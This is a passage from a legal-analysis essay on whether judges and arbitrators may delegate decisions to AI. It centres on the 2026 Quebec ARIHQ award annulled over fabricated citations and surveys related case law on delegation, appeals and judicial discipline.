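Losing parties can also argue that the wrong person, or no person at all, made the decision. *Delegation* means letting another person or a machine make a decision that the law or the parties assigned to a named decision-maker. Courts allow judges, arbitrators and officials considerable help with research and drafting, as long as they decide the case themselves. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitral award because it found that the arbitrator had delegated the decision to an AI system. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, this is the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning. But the court inferred the delegation from fake citations, and a machine-made decision without them would be much harder to challenge.

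### The duty to decide in person

The leading American case is *Morgan v. United States* (1936). The Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum fees for agents who sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents alleged that he had signed the order without hearing or reading any of the evidence. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear". Subordinates could collect, sift and analyse the evidence, but the officer who decided had to weigh it himself.

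In practice this rule demanded little. Before the case returned to the Supreme Court in 1938, the Secretary testified that he had dipped into the record to get its drift, read the agents' briefs and talked to his staff. The Court declined to examine his thinking any further. It struck down the order because he had adopted findings prepared by the officials who had argued the case against the agents, without giving the agents a chance to answer them. The Court's 1941 ruling in the same dispute then barred such questions about an official's thinking. American officials must therefore consider the evidence, but the people affected can rarely ask whether the officials did so.

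Judges have a similar duty. In *La Buy v. Howes Leather* (1957), a federal judge with a crowded calendar sent two long antitrust cases to a special master for trial. The Supreme Court held that the referral came close to abdicating the judicial function and that court congestion did not justify it. A heavy caseload is also the most common reason given for letting machines draft decisions.

For arbitrators, the duty comes from the parties' agreement. The parties choose a particular person for their expertise and judgment, so lawyers call the appointment *intuitu personae*, or personal to the arbitrator. The law firm Gleiss Lutz emphasises this feature of the Quebec ruling. French law goes further. Mayer Brown notes that article 1450 of France's Code of Civil Procedure allows only a natural person to act as arbitrator.

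Government ministers have much more freedom to delegate. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), an English food company challenged the wartime requisition of its factory because a civil servant, not the minister, had made the decision. Lord Greene held that ministers have far too many functions to perform each one personally, so an official's decision counts in law as the minister's own. The minister remains answerable to Parliament for it.

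The *Carltona* rule has exceptions for decisions that Parliament meant a minister to take personally. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed the Irish republican politician Gerry Adams's convictions from the 1970s for trying to escape from internment. It held that his detention was invalid because a junior minister had signed the order and nothing showed that the Secretary of State had considered the case, as the law required.

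The *Carltona* rule, which lets officials exercise a minister's powers, probably does not cover machines. It depends on officials answering to the minister and the minister answering to Parliament, and nobody can discipline a computer program. Legislatures have tended to give express permission instead. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make certain benefit decisions if an official is responsible for operating it, and Australia's Migration Act treats some computer decisions as the minister's own. No comparable general rule lets judges or arbitrators delegate their decisions.

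### What clerks and tribunal secretaries may do

Arbitrators often employ a *tribunal secretary*, usually a younger lawyer, who organises the case and may help with drafting. In *P v Q* (2017), the English High Court considered how far that help can go. The chairman of a London tribunal wrote an email asking the secretary for a reaction to one side's latest letter, but sent it to that side's solicitors by mistake. That side asked the court to remove the other two arbitrators, arguing among other things that the two had left too much to the chairman and the secretary.

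Mr Justice Popplewell refused the application. He said that arbitrators must bring their own independent judgment to every decision, and that the safest course is not to ask a secretary for views on the merits. But asking is not necessarily delegation, because an arbitrator can hear someone else's opinion and still form their own. In a separate ruling, he refused to order disclosure of the arbitrators' communications with the secretary.

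Russia made a more ambitious argument against three 2014 awards ordering it to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. The tribunal's assistant had billed 3,006 hours, more than any of the three arbitrators. A linguist hired by Russia compared writing styles and concluded that the assistant had probably written about 70% of the main parts of the awards. The Hague Court of Appeal rejected the challenge in 2020, holding that arbitrators may let an assistant draft parts of an award if they make the decisions and take responsibility for the text. The Dutch Supreme Court left that ruling in place in 2021.

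The courts in these cases distinguished writing a decision from making it, which helps anyone defending a machine draft. On the Dutch court's reasoning, even proof that an AI system wrote 70% of an award would not be enough to set it aside. The challenger would also have to show that the arbitrators had not made the decisions themselves, and after *P v Q* an English court might not order the arbitrators to hand over the evidence.

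### The award with no real authorities

The public health service in Montreal used the Osman health centre to house adults who needed care. The centre claimed 1,225,000 Canadian dollars for a period between 2019 and 2022 when it had places available but was not paid. The health authority, now part of Santé Québec, gave its final refusal in November 2021. A national agreement gave care providers 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement. ARIHQ, the association that represents them, sent one in August 2024, almost three years after the refusal.

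The arbitrator was Michel Jeanniot, a lawyer from a list of ten names attached to the agreement. On July 7, 2025, he held a half-day hearing on whether the claim was too late. ARIHQ and Osman argued that Quebec law does not let a contract shorten the three-year limitation period. Jeanniot disagreed and dismissed the claim on August 8.

Jeanniot's legal analysis cited an academic article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award, none of which existed. The reference numbers for the court decisions led to real cases on unrelated subjects. Quebec's legal information service confirmed that the award was fictitious. A real decision with a similar number concerned a deadline in the Labour Code, but Jeanniot had cited the award to support deadlines set by contract.

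In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), ARIHQ and Osman asked the Quebec Superior Court to annul the award. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected their argument about the limitation period because a court cannot annul an award for an error of law. He then considered whether Jeanniot had followed the procedure the parties had agreed on.

Santé Québec replied that the use of AI is not among the grounds for annulment in Quebec's Code of Civil Procedure. Sheehan agreed, but held that a serious breach of the agreed procedure is a ground, whatever form it takes. He applied a two-step test:

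- **Seriousness.** The breach must be significant and call the integrity of the arbitration into question. A formality that harmed nobody is not enough.
- **Effect.** The court then weighs the nature of the breach, the damage to the integrity of the process and the influence on the award.

Sheehan gave several reasons why arbitrators may not delegate their decisions. The parties are entitled to a decision from the person they chose, and the public needs to trust the process. Writing reasons also tests a decision. He quoted Quebec's Court of Appeal, which observed that people often discover a first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. This is a strong objection to a machine draft, because the person who signs it may never try to justify the decision.

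Sheehan also relied on the secrecy of deliberations. Quebec's appeal court had held that arbitrators must not discuss a case with outsiders once they begin deliberating, so that the award "reflects the opinion of the arbitrators alone". Sheehan added that information given to an AI tool enters its database and may reach other users. This claim is too broad. Whether information is stored or shared depends on the tool and the provider's terms, and a system that runs entirely on the arbitrator's own computer need not send information to anyone.

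Santé Québec objected that no expert had testified that Jeanniot used AI. Sheehan answered that civil cases require proof only on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not). Every authority Jeanniot's own analysis relied on was imaginary or, in the case of the similarly numbered labour decision, did not support him. Sheehan concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and abdicated his role of reviewing the result.

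On April 22, 2026, Sheehan annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator. The law firms' published commentaries mention no appeal. The judgment also awarded court costs, which the losing party ordinarily pays in Quebec. The losing party was Santé Québec, which had won the arbitration and was not the source of the citations that led to the annulment. Sheehan did not order Jeanniot to pay anyone, and nobody had asked him to decide whether Jeanniot was liable.

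### Delegation or carelessness?

Jeanniot gave a different account to *Global Arbitration Review*, a trade publication. According to Mayer Brown, he said he drafted the award himself after assessing the facts and the contract. He said he then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, "without any intention of altering the substance of the reasoning", and did not check them because he trusted the service. The judgment does not record this explanation.

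If the arbitrator's account is right, he made the decision and delegated only the research. The fake citations prove that he did not look up the sources, but they do not prove that a machine chose the result. An arbitrator who wrote every word and then added the machine's references would leave much the same evidence as one who asked the machine to decide the case.

Sheehan's conclusion has some merit, though. Several paragraphs of the award only describe what the imaginary courts had held, so the tool seems to have supplied legal propositions as well as footnotes. An arbitrator who accepts a rule of law only because a machine supplied it has let the machine settle that point. But Jeanniot says he had already reached his conclusion by then, and nothing in the judgment rules this out.

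Lawyers disagree on whether the case shows delegation or carelessness. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* treats the complete absence of valid authorities as a sign that Jeanniot had delegated the whole decision. *No Delegation of Judgment* (Dubreuille, 2026) argues that the court punished delegation, which would have been just as wrong without AI. Jeffrey Hamera, an American arbitration lawyer quoted in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* (Simson, 2026), thought Jeanniot "really wasn't diligent". Hamera's description fits the proven facts best, because carelessness explains all of them without assuming anything about who chose the result.

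The delegation label matters because carelessness alone would probably not have been enough to annul the award. If Jeanniot had misread three real cases, that would have been an error of law, which the court could not correct. Sheehan treated the fake citations as delegation, which made the complaint about procedure rather than bad research.

Whether machine drafting counts as delegation could also affect whether an arbitrator owes damages under Quebec's exception for gross fault. An arbitrator who decides personally but trusts a research tool too much has a better defence than one who knowingly lets a machine decide, although checking none of the sources might still count as gross carelessness.

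A rule that infers delegation from fake citations will also miss much of the delegation it is meant to prevent:

| How the award was written | Who decided | Visible evidence | Likely result under *ARIHQ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arbitrator decides, then adds unchecked AI authorities that turn out to be fake | Arbitrator | Fake authorities at the centre of the reasoning | Annulled |
| AI polishes the text and adds one fake case on a side issue | Arbitrator | One fake case | Probably stands |
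| AI decides and cites only real cases; the arbitrator signs unread | AI system | None | Stands unless a log or an admission comes to light |

The last situation is the clearest example of delegation, but the losing party would have as little evidence of it as the tenant faced with a fluent draft. As AI systems invent fewer cases, this kind of evidence will become rarer, but arbitrators will not necessarily decide more disputes themselves.

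### Would checking have changed the result?

Sheehan held that the breach had probably had an important effect on the outcome, because a closer check might have led Jeanniot to reconsider. But Sheehan himself cited a real appeal court decision that upheld a 120-day notice requirement in a construction contract, when he rejected the argument about limitation periods. An arbitrator who had done the research properly could have found that case and dismissed the claim anyway.

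Other parts of the judgment support Sheehan's view. The question was unsettled, since another arbitrator had reached the opposite result. Jeanniot had also cited his imaginary cases to describe the 90-day limit as a contractual forfeiture of the right to sue. Sheehan wrote that under Quebec law a forfeiture has to come from a statute, not a contract. Real research might have exposed that mistake, and an arbitrator who noticed it would have had to find another basis for the result. On this evidence, it seems fair to say that the outcome might have been different, but harder to justify saying that it probably would have been.

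Courts elsewhere could require a stronger link between the defect and the result. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* notes that Quebec's rule closely resembles provisions in the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing foreign awards, and in the United Nations' model arbitration law. Courts applying these texts generally look for a serious defect, and some ask whether the result would have been different without it. Mayer Brown explains that a challenger in England would need to show that the tribunal might well have reached another conclusion. An English court could therefore uphold an award that cites invented authorities if the result is obviously correct.

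Sheehan suggested, though he did not need to settle the point, that a court hearing an ordinary appeal might likewise uphold a judge's decision despite a breach of procedure if the decision contained no error. A litigant who proved that a judge had delegated a decision to a machine could therefore still lose if the machine had made no error.

### When the parties agree to a machine

An arbitrator's duty comes from the parties' choice, so the parties may be able to waive it. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* suggests that parties who expressly agree to let AI decide will have very little room to challenge the award for unlawful delegation. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator relies on that kind of agreement, although its parties agree to a machine draft with human review rather than a decision by a machine alone.

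Consent would therefore not protect every award the service issues. If the human arbitrator signed a draft without opening it, the losing party could argue that it never received the review it agreed to. This argument is stronger than Phillips's complaint about his Nevada judge because the promised procedure is in writing. The losing party would still need evidence of what the arbitrator did, which parties do not normally have.

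In arbitrations without such an agreement, professional guidance is stricter than *ARIHQ*. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a London-based professional body, advises arbitrators to avoid giving AI tools any task that could influence their decisions, including legal research and applying the law to the facts. Read literally, this advice would rule out much of what arbitrators already use research tools for. Sheehan accepted that lawyers increasingly use AI to find precedents and summarise documents, and saw nothing inherently wrong with a reliable tool.

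### LaPaglia v. Valve

The American case on the same question ended without an answer. John LaPaglia, a customer of the video game company Valve, brought claims over game prices and a defective game in an arbitration run by the American Arbitration Association. He lost, and in April 2025 he asked a federal court in California to annul the award, arguing that the arbitrator had exceeded his powers by handing the decision to AI.

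LaPaglia's petition relied on circumstantial evidence. The arbitrator had allegedly told the lawyers that he wanted to finish before a trip to the Galápagos Islands, and had mentioned using ChatGPT to write a short article. He issued a 29-page award 15 days after the last briefs, over the winter holidays. LaPaglia said that the award contained facts that were untrue or absent from the record. His lawyers' office had also entered a passage into ChatGPT, and the output was that the passage's awkward and repetitive style suggested a machine had written it.

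Most of this evidence is weak. Arbitrators often work quickly, and a person who uses ChatGPT for a hobby article may not use it to decide cases. ChatGPT's assessment deserves almost no weight, because chatbots cannot reliably determine whether a person or a machine wrote a passage. The untraceable facts are the most serious part of the accusation. They resemble the fake authorities in *ARIHQ*, but a human arbitrator can also misremember the evidence.

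The court dismissed the challenge in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. The Federal Arbitration Act lets federal courts annul awards but does not by itself give them the power to hear such requests, so a challenger needs another basis for jurisdiction. The court therefore did not decide whether letting AI write an award would exceed an arbitrator's powers. Even a court with jurisdiction might have found the evidence too weak to order the arbitrator to explain himself.

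### Does an official decision need human thought?

An Australian taxpayer, Pintarich, lost a large sum because a court held that a computer-generated letter was not a decision. He owed tax and interest, and in December 2014 the tax office sent him a letter saying that he could settle the debt, including the interest, by paying A$839,115.43 by the end of January. He paid, but the office later demanded the rest of the interest, saying it had never agreed to waive it.

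In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an official typed some details into a template, and a computer produced a letter that appeared to waive the interest on Pintarich's tax debt. Two of the three federal appeal judges held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward sign of it. The letter was an outward sign, but nobody had actually considered waiving the interest, so there was no decision to bind the tax office.

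Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when officials increasingly leave decisions to computers, and that people must be able to rely on what an agency sends them. His view has obvious practical appeal, because the majority's rule let the government disown its own letter on the ground that no official had thought about it, and left the taxpayer to suffer for the agency's carelessness.

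The same rule could help someone harmed by a machine draft. If a judge or official signs a text without reading it, the loser could argue that there was no mental process and therefore no decision. But the winner could lose a sound judgment on the same argument, perhaps years later, and courts would be reluctant to accept that uncertainty. *Pintarich* also differs because the official there had never meant to decide the question, whereas a judge who signs an unread order at least means to dispose of the case.

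Canadian immigration officers process applications with Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that displays information from the main case system. Applicants argued that its use made the process unfair, but the Federal Court rejected their challenges because the evidence showed that an officer had made each decision. When Santé Québec relied on these cases in *ARIHQ*, the Quebec Superior Court distinguished them because officers had made the decisions, and noted that, according to the immigration department, Chinook does not use AI to make decisions. It would be harder to determine whether an officer had made the decision if a tool had drafted the refusal and its reasons.

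### When human review is too thin to count

European data protection law addresses the human's contribution more directly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions made with explicit consent, needed for a contract, or authorised by a law with suitable safeguards.

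The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the article broadly in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The bureau argued that it only calculated a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the bureau could avoid the law by attributing the decision to the bank, while the bank could not explain how the bureau reached its score.

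The same reasoning could apply to an AI draft. If officials nearly always sign what the system writes, the draft may be the real decision and the signature a formality. But the court did not say how much influence is too much, and officials could also be signing so often because the drafts are right.

A Dutch case about drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for alleged fraud offers a more practical test. Uber said employees had reviewed the automated findings. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal was not convinced that their involvement had been much more than symbolic, because Uber had not adequately shown what they did. European regulators' guidance similarly requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result and to consider all the relevant information.

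In the American and English cases, the loser has to produce evidence to overcome the presumption that the decision-maker did the job properly, whereas under the GDPR the organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complied. An agency that kept no record of its officials' review could lose for that reason. The regulation also entitles people to compensation from the organisation for damage that a breach causes, without having to sue the official who signed.

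Article 22 has limited reach. It protects people, not companies, so it would not have helped the businesses in most commercial arbitrations. A national law can also authorise automated decisions if it includes safeguards. Data protection authorities cannot supervise courts acting in their judicial role, so mostly other courts handle complaints about judges.

### Is an AI system like a law clerk?

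Defenders of machine drafting often compare it to the work of law clerks, and *ARIHQ* supports part of the comparison. The Quebec Superior Court said its rule does not forbid researchers, clerks or help with translation, as long as the decision-maker remains responsible for the drafting.

The comparison is sound for a judge who has already decided. If the judge knows the result and the reasons, and checks the text against them, it makes little difference to the parties whether a recent graduate or a machine chose the words. A machine may even be better at some tasks, because it can search a long file without getting tired and can link each statement of fact to a page in the record, as the tool in the Los Angeles experiment did.

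The comparison between an AI system and a law clerk is weaker when the judge relies on the assistant's judgment. A judge can ask a clerk why a draft dismisses a witness, or whether the clerk opened a particular exhibit, and a conscientious clerk will admit skipping it. An AI system will also answer such questions, but its answer is newly generated text that may not describe how it produced the draft. A clerk also has a professional reputation to protect and may need the judge's recommendation for the next job. The company that makes an AI system cares about its reputation too, but it does not learn of most errors in individual cases.

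Clerks and models also differ in independence. The judge chooses the clerk, who owes a duty of confidentiality and must stay out of cases involving a personal interest. A vendor chooses how its model behaves and can change it without consulting any judge. The same model may also assist one side's lawyers and the appeal court, so an error could go unnoticed at several stages that are meant to be independent checks.

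The clerk exception never allowed judges to sign a draft unread, but there is no way to enforce that limit, because a clerk's work is confidential and hardly anyone outside chambers can find out what the judge did. Judges who rely too heavily on clerks have mostly escaped notice.

The legal scholar Richard Re identifies a deeper objection to the comparison in "Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions" (2024). In a passage that Sheehan quoted, Re observes that people often care not just whether a good justification exists, but partly "whether the deciding court itself has adduced an acceptable justification". On that view, excellent reasons from a machine would not be enough unless the judge adopted them after thinking about the case. The same would be true of a clerk's reasons, so the objection concerns how judges use assistants, not only what kind of assistant they use.

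Quebec's courts have since treated the two differently. In September 2026 they jointly issued guidelines stressing that judging must remain a human responsibility, according to *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (The Canadian Press, 2026). *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) says the guidelines followed a newspaper report in March about a Quebec judge whose AI-written decision cited fake cases.

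The guidelines let judges use AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, and to find information in a specified set of sources. Judges may not use it to analyse facts, assess credibility, determine the outcome or draft the reasons. This is stricter than the rule for clerks, and it preserves the work that forces a judge to learn the case. But a litigant who sees only the final judgment cannot tell whether the judge asked AI to rephrase existing text or to write it from scratch, because the results can be equally polished.

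## Can appeals, discipline or state compensation replace personal liability?

A party who cannot sue the judge can still appeal, file a disciplinary complaint or, in some countries, claim compensation from the state. Appeals are the most useful of these, but the losing party has to find the error and be able to pay for the challenge. Arbitration decisions usually cannot be appealed. Disciplinary bodies mostly refuse to examine rulings, and states that offer compensation for judges' mistakes very rarely pay it.

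### Five steps to a correction

An error in a signed decision does not get corrected unless the loser notices it, can afford to challenge it, has a ground that a court will hear, can prove it, and then wins. Even if 80% of errors survived each step, only about a third would survive all five. The steps are not equally hard for every error:

| Step | An invented witness in a judgment | A missed argument in a judgment | A missed argument in an arbitral award |
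|---|---|---|---|
| Notice it | Easy for a party who reads closely | Possible, if the party knows the file | Possible, if the party knows the file |
| Afford a challenge | Sometimes a letter to the judge is enough | Usually needs an appeal | Needs a court application |
| Have a ground | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Prove it | From the record | From the record | From the record, if there is one |
| Win | Likely if the witness mattered | Uncertain | Unlikely |

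The simplest way to correct a mistake is to ask the judge who made it. In American federal courts, a party has 28 days after a judgment to ask the judge to change it. The lawyers who found the errors in Judge Neals's and Judge Wingate's orders got the orders withdrawn within days, without an appeal. This especially helped the drug company in the New Jersey case. A defendant usually cannot appeal immediately when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a lawsuit, so the company might otherwise have had to defend the whole case first.

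The federal filing fee for an appeal is only about $600, but paying a lawyer to study the record and write a brief often costs tens of thousands of dollars. Someone who has lost $10,000 because of a bad draft will rarely find an appeal worthwhile. About half of federal appeals come from people without a lawyer, who may not spot a fake precedent.

A party who finds a fake precedent in a decision can still lose the appeal. American appeals courts review the judgment, not the opinion that explains it, so they can uphold a result for reasons the trial judge never gave. They also disregard errors that did not affect a party's substantial rights. Both rules are sensible, since a party who deserved to lose is not harmed by a fake citation, but they allow a judge to sign an opinion that cites invented authorities and still be affirmed.

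### How often losers appeal and win

A US Justice Department study of about 8,300 civil trials concluded in large counties in 2001 found that litigants appealed roughly 15% of them. Appeals courts decided a little over half of those appeals on the merits, and in about a third of these they reversed or changed the trial court's decision. Appeals therefore altered the result in about 3% of the trials.

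That 3% is not an error rate, because some losers settled, some accepted a wrong decision when an appeal cost too much, and some reversals concerned reasonable disagreements about the law. The cases that went to trial were also those in which litigants had the most at stake and had already paid for lawyers. Most defendants in the Los Angeles debt cases never responded to the lawsuit, so hardly any would appeal a default judgment, even though the audit found that courts should have refused 4% of those judgments.

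In a 2016 study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies government procedure, the law professors Jonah Gelbach and David Marcus found that federal courts sent back about 45% of the disability benefit refusals that claimants challenged. The administrative law judges who sign those refusals have absolute immunity. Only a small share of rejected claimants go to court, and lawyers choose the stronger cases, so the figure does not prove that 45% of all refusals are defective. But some claimants with good cases almost certainly did not sue. The Social Security Administration's judges also kept issuing refusals that courts would not accept, despite the claimants' high success rate, which suggests that reversals alone are a weak incentive for judges with heavy caseloads.

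### What the loser knows

Shavell's 1995 argument for appeals depends on losing parties knowing where the errors are. Because the higher court hears only the cases they bring, appeals can cost society less than improving every trial. The same reasoning explains why losing parties start appeals, instead of higher courts choosing which trials to re-examine.

Suppose trial judges issue 1,000 decisions and 50 are wrong. If losers can tell which decisions are wrong, and appeals are affordable and accurate, 50 appeals correct all 50 errors. If losers cannot tell and 15% of them appeal anyway, the higher court hears 150 appeals, three times as many. Only seven or eight of those concern a wrong decision, so more than 40 errors remain.

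Machine drafting does not necessarily move litigants from the first situation to the second. Shavell's argument requires the loser to know that the result is wrong, and people often know this without seeing how the decision was drafted. A tenant who gave the court a letter can see that the judgment does not mention it. A witness who gave truthful testimony knows that the judge was wrong to disbelieve it.

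The argument is weaker for questions of law, because the loser has no private knowledge of them. It is also weaker where the appeals court defers to the trial judge. A witness who was wrongly disbelieved knows about the error, but under the rule in *Anderson* that knowledge will rarely be enough to overturn the finding. The most serious loss is therefore of information about how the judge reached the finding, which is what the appeals court relies on when it defers.

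AI could also help people who lose a case. Someone without a lawyer can now ask a chatbot to look for fake citations in the judgment or compare it with the case file, and then check the answers. This would make the first of the five steps much easier. But the same tools make it easy to write a plausible appeal against a correct decision, and if judges receive many more of these, the appeals that point out real errors will be harder to find. No study seems to have measured which effect is larger.

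### Why awards are harder to correct

Section 10 of the Federal Arbitration Act allows an American award to be annulled only on narrow grounds, which do not include ordinary legal error. Section 11 allows corrections of obvious mistakes, such as an evident miscalculation. A party must serve an application to annul an award within three months of the award.

In *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008), a landlord and the toy company Mattel disputed who should pay to clean up contaminated well water at a former factory site in Oregon. They agreed to arbitrate and, for added protection, required the court to overturn the award if the arbitrator made a legal error. The arbitrator ruled for Mattel, and a federal judge found such an error. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Federal Arbitration Act's grounds for overturning an award are exclusive, so parties cannot add to them by contract. It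 worried that arbitration would otherwise become a first step before a slow and expensive court case.

The decision left other routes open. Later the same year, the Supreme Court of California held that California law allows parties to agree to review for legal error. Parties can also agree to allow appeals to a second panel of arbitrators, an option the American Arbitration Association offers. Both options require consent, and most people do not plan for a defective award when they sign a contract.

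*Oxford Health Plans v. Sutter* (2013) shows how little court review is left without such an agreement. An insurer argued that an arbitrator had badly misread its contract with a doctor. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the only question was whether the arbitrator had "(even arguably) interpreted the parties' contract", not whether the interpretation was right. That test protects almost any award. But the arbitrator must have interpreted the contract, so a party who could prove that only a machine had done so would have a decent argument that the arbitrator exceeded the powers granted. Without that proof, a reasoned award looks like the arbitrator's own interpretation.

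A challenger also has to apply to the right court. Denise Badgerow, a financial adviser in Louisiana, lost an arbitration over her dismissal and asked a state court to annul the award, alleging fraud. Her opponents moved the case to federal court. In *Badgerow v. Walters* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that a federal court can hear such a case only if the application to annul gives it jurisdiction. It is not enough that the original dispute involved federal law. In practice, the parties usually have to come from different states and be disputing more than $75,000. Badgerow and her opponents were all from Louisiana, so her case belonged in state court.

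State courts can hear these applications, so parties still have a remedy after *Badgerow*. But a party who files in federal court by mistake may miss the state deadline, unless the state court is willing to extend it. In California, a party has 100 days after receiving an award to ask the state's courts to annul it. John LaPaglia's challenge to the award he blamed on ChatGPT spent about eight months in federal court before the judge dismissed it for lack of jurisdiction.

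Challenges to arbitral awards rarely succeed in other countries either. Studies of Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court, where parties often challenge international awards, put the success rate at about 7%. In England, about 1% of the applications made between 2015 and 2017 to set aside awards for serious irregularity succeeded. England also allows appeals on a point of law with the court's permission, but the rules of the main arbitral institutions exclude them. These low success rates could mean either that arbitrators make few serious mistakes or that the grounds for challenge are too narrow to cover most mistakes.

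### Questions the loser may not ask

Machine drafting makes the biggest difference at the stage of proof. The U.S. Supreme Court's 1941 decision in *Morgan* still governs challenges to American officials. It barred lawyers from questioning the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had studied the record. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Court confirmed that an official who has given formal findings need not explain them in person unless there is a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior".

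Challengers occasionally show that an official's stated reason was not the real one. In 2019 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, after internal documents showed that officials had settled on the question first and looked for a justification afterwards. But those challengers included several states with large legal teams, and the trial judge was willing to order disclosure. A person refused a benefit will seldom have that legal support or a judge willing to order disclosure.

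Judges are even better protected from disclosure than officials. The US Freedom of Information Act does not apply to courts, so nobody can use it to request a judge's drafts or prompts. German law requires judges to keep silent about their deliberations even after they retire, and French law makes an arbitral tribunal's deliberations secret. These rules exist so that judges can change their minds and disagree in private, which is a good reason to protect a deliberation that took place. It is less clear why secrecy should also cover the fact that none did. A court could ask whether a judge opened a file without asking what the judge thought of it, but no court seems to have drawn that distinction for AI drafts yet.

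### Complaints against federal judges

Anyone can file a misconduct complaint against a US federal judge under a 1980 statute. The complaint goes to the chief judge of the regional appeals court, who can dismiss it or appoint a committee to investigate. A judicial council can then reprimand the judge or temporarily stop assigning them new cases, but only Congress can remove a judge from office, through impeachment.

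Chief judges receive more than a thousand complaints a year and dismiss nearly all of them, often because the complaint is "directly related to the merits" of a ruling. Under the statute, the chief judge "may" dismiss such a complaint, but the judiciary's rules leave little choice because they exclude these allegations from the definition of misconduct. According to a 2023 order published by Justia, a legal database, such allegations "must be dismissed".

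In an order on a 2026 complaint, the Eleventh Circuit explained that complaints about the merits of a ruling are excluded to protect judges' independence, so that nobody can use a misconduct complaint as a second way to attack a decision. Any allegation that questions whether a ruling was correct, "without more", is about the merits. In another 2026 matter, the court dismissed the attacks on a judge's rulings on this ground and the remaining claims for lack of evidence that the judge had an improper motive. Neither order appears to involve AI, but the same rule would apply to a party who complained that a ruling cited fake cases.

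Under a narrow exception, ignoring the law can be misconduct in extreme cases. Chief Judge Sutton, who also wrote the Michigan unemployment decision, accepted this in the Judicial Council of the Sixth Circuit's *In re Complaint of Judicial Misconduct* in December 2025, when he dismissed a complaint against a judge in Washington over a deportation case. The complainant needs clear and convincing evidence that the judge departed from the law intentionally, out of disagreement or "willful indifference". Trusting a draft too much does not meet that standard, but continuing to sign drafts unread after being warned about fake cases might, although nobody appears to have tested the argument.

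A better approach would be to complain about how the judge worked. A claim that the judge signed a ruling without reading it does not concern the merits, at least not directly, whereas a claim that the judge got the law wrong does. The judiciary's commentary on its rules similarly treats a claim that a judge conspired with a prosecutor to reach a particular result as being about the conspiracy, not the ruling. The complaint would still need evidence, and a chief judge can dismiss one that has too little to suggest misconduct. Proof is again a problem because the person complaining cannot see the chambers' files. Unlike an appeals court, however, a chief judge can ask the judge what happened before deciding whether to investigate.

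### Has any judge been disciplined?

No American judge appears to have been publicly disciplined for signing a ruling that contained an AI error. Before Neals and Wingate explained themselves, Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use* quoted the law professor Christina Frohock, who thought the public might never learn what had happened. She pointed out that judges can demand an explanation from lawyers who file fake citations, but lawyers "can't make the same demand of judges". Federal rules also require lawyers to certify what they sign, and no equivalent rule applies to judges.

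Frohock was too pessimistic about the explanations, but they came only because a senator asked for them. Mississippi Today's *Federal judge in Mississippi admits staff used AI to draft inaccurate order* (2025) reports that Wingate's admission followed months of speculation. Frohock's prediction about discipline has held so far. Bruce Green, another professor quoted by Law360, said that citing nonexistent decisions breaches a judge's duty to work competently and diligently, whether or not AI was the cause. But he thought that a sanction for a single incident was "highly unlikely" and that embarrassment would be enough to teach the lesson.

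Courts have other ways to deal with a judge whose work is poor. The Fifth Circuit took a case away from Wingate in 2016 because he was slow to rule, and the following year the chief judge of his court stopped giving him new civil cases until he reduced his backlog. Neither step was a punishment or required proof of misconduct. But careless reading is harder to measure from a court's own records than delay is.

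When a lawyer supplied the fake authorities, only the lawyer was punished. The Supreme Court of Georgia barred the prosecutor in the murder appeal from appearing before it for six months and ordered her to take extra training, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2026). The Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026) reports that a California appeals court fined a lawyer $5,000 for repeatedly citing invented cases in a dispute over a dog. The court commissioner who approved the order had become a judge by then. The lawyers were more to blame because they introduced the cases, but the people responsible for deciding whether the lawyers were right also missed the errors.

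State disciplinary bodies have more power than federal ones and are somewhat more willing to use it. The Florida Supreme Court suspended a judge for 30 days for sharing a fabricated recording of a chief judge during her election campaign (Law360's *Fla. Judge Suspended For 30 Days Over Bogus Recording*). Because this was campaign conduct, the court did not have to question a judicial ruling to discipline her. The Arizona Commission on Judicial Conduct dismissed a complaint in March 2026, noting that it cannot overturn rulings and needs clear and convincing evidence of misconduct. The complainant had attached an AI-generated report on the case and described it as impartial, and disciplinary bodies may receive more complaints like this.

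Brazil's National Council of Justice opened an inquiry in 2023 into a federal judge whose ruling cited precedents that ChatGPT had invented. In October 2025 an appeals court in the Argentine province of Chubut annulled a robbery conviction because the judgment still contained a chatbot's note that the text was ready to copy and paste. The court ordered a new trial before a different judge and alerted the province's highest court to the original judge's conduct.

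### The New York bill

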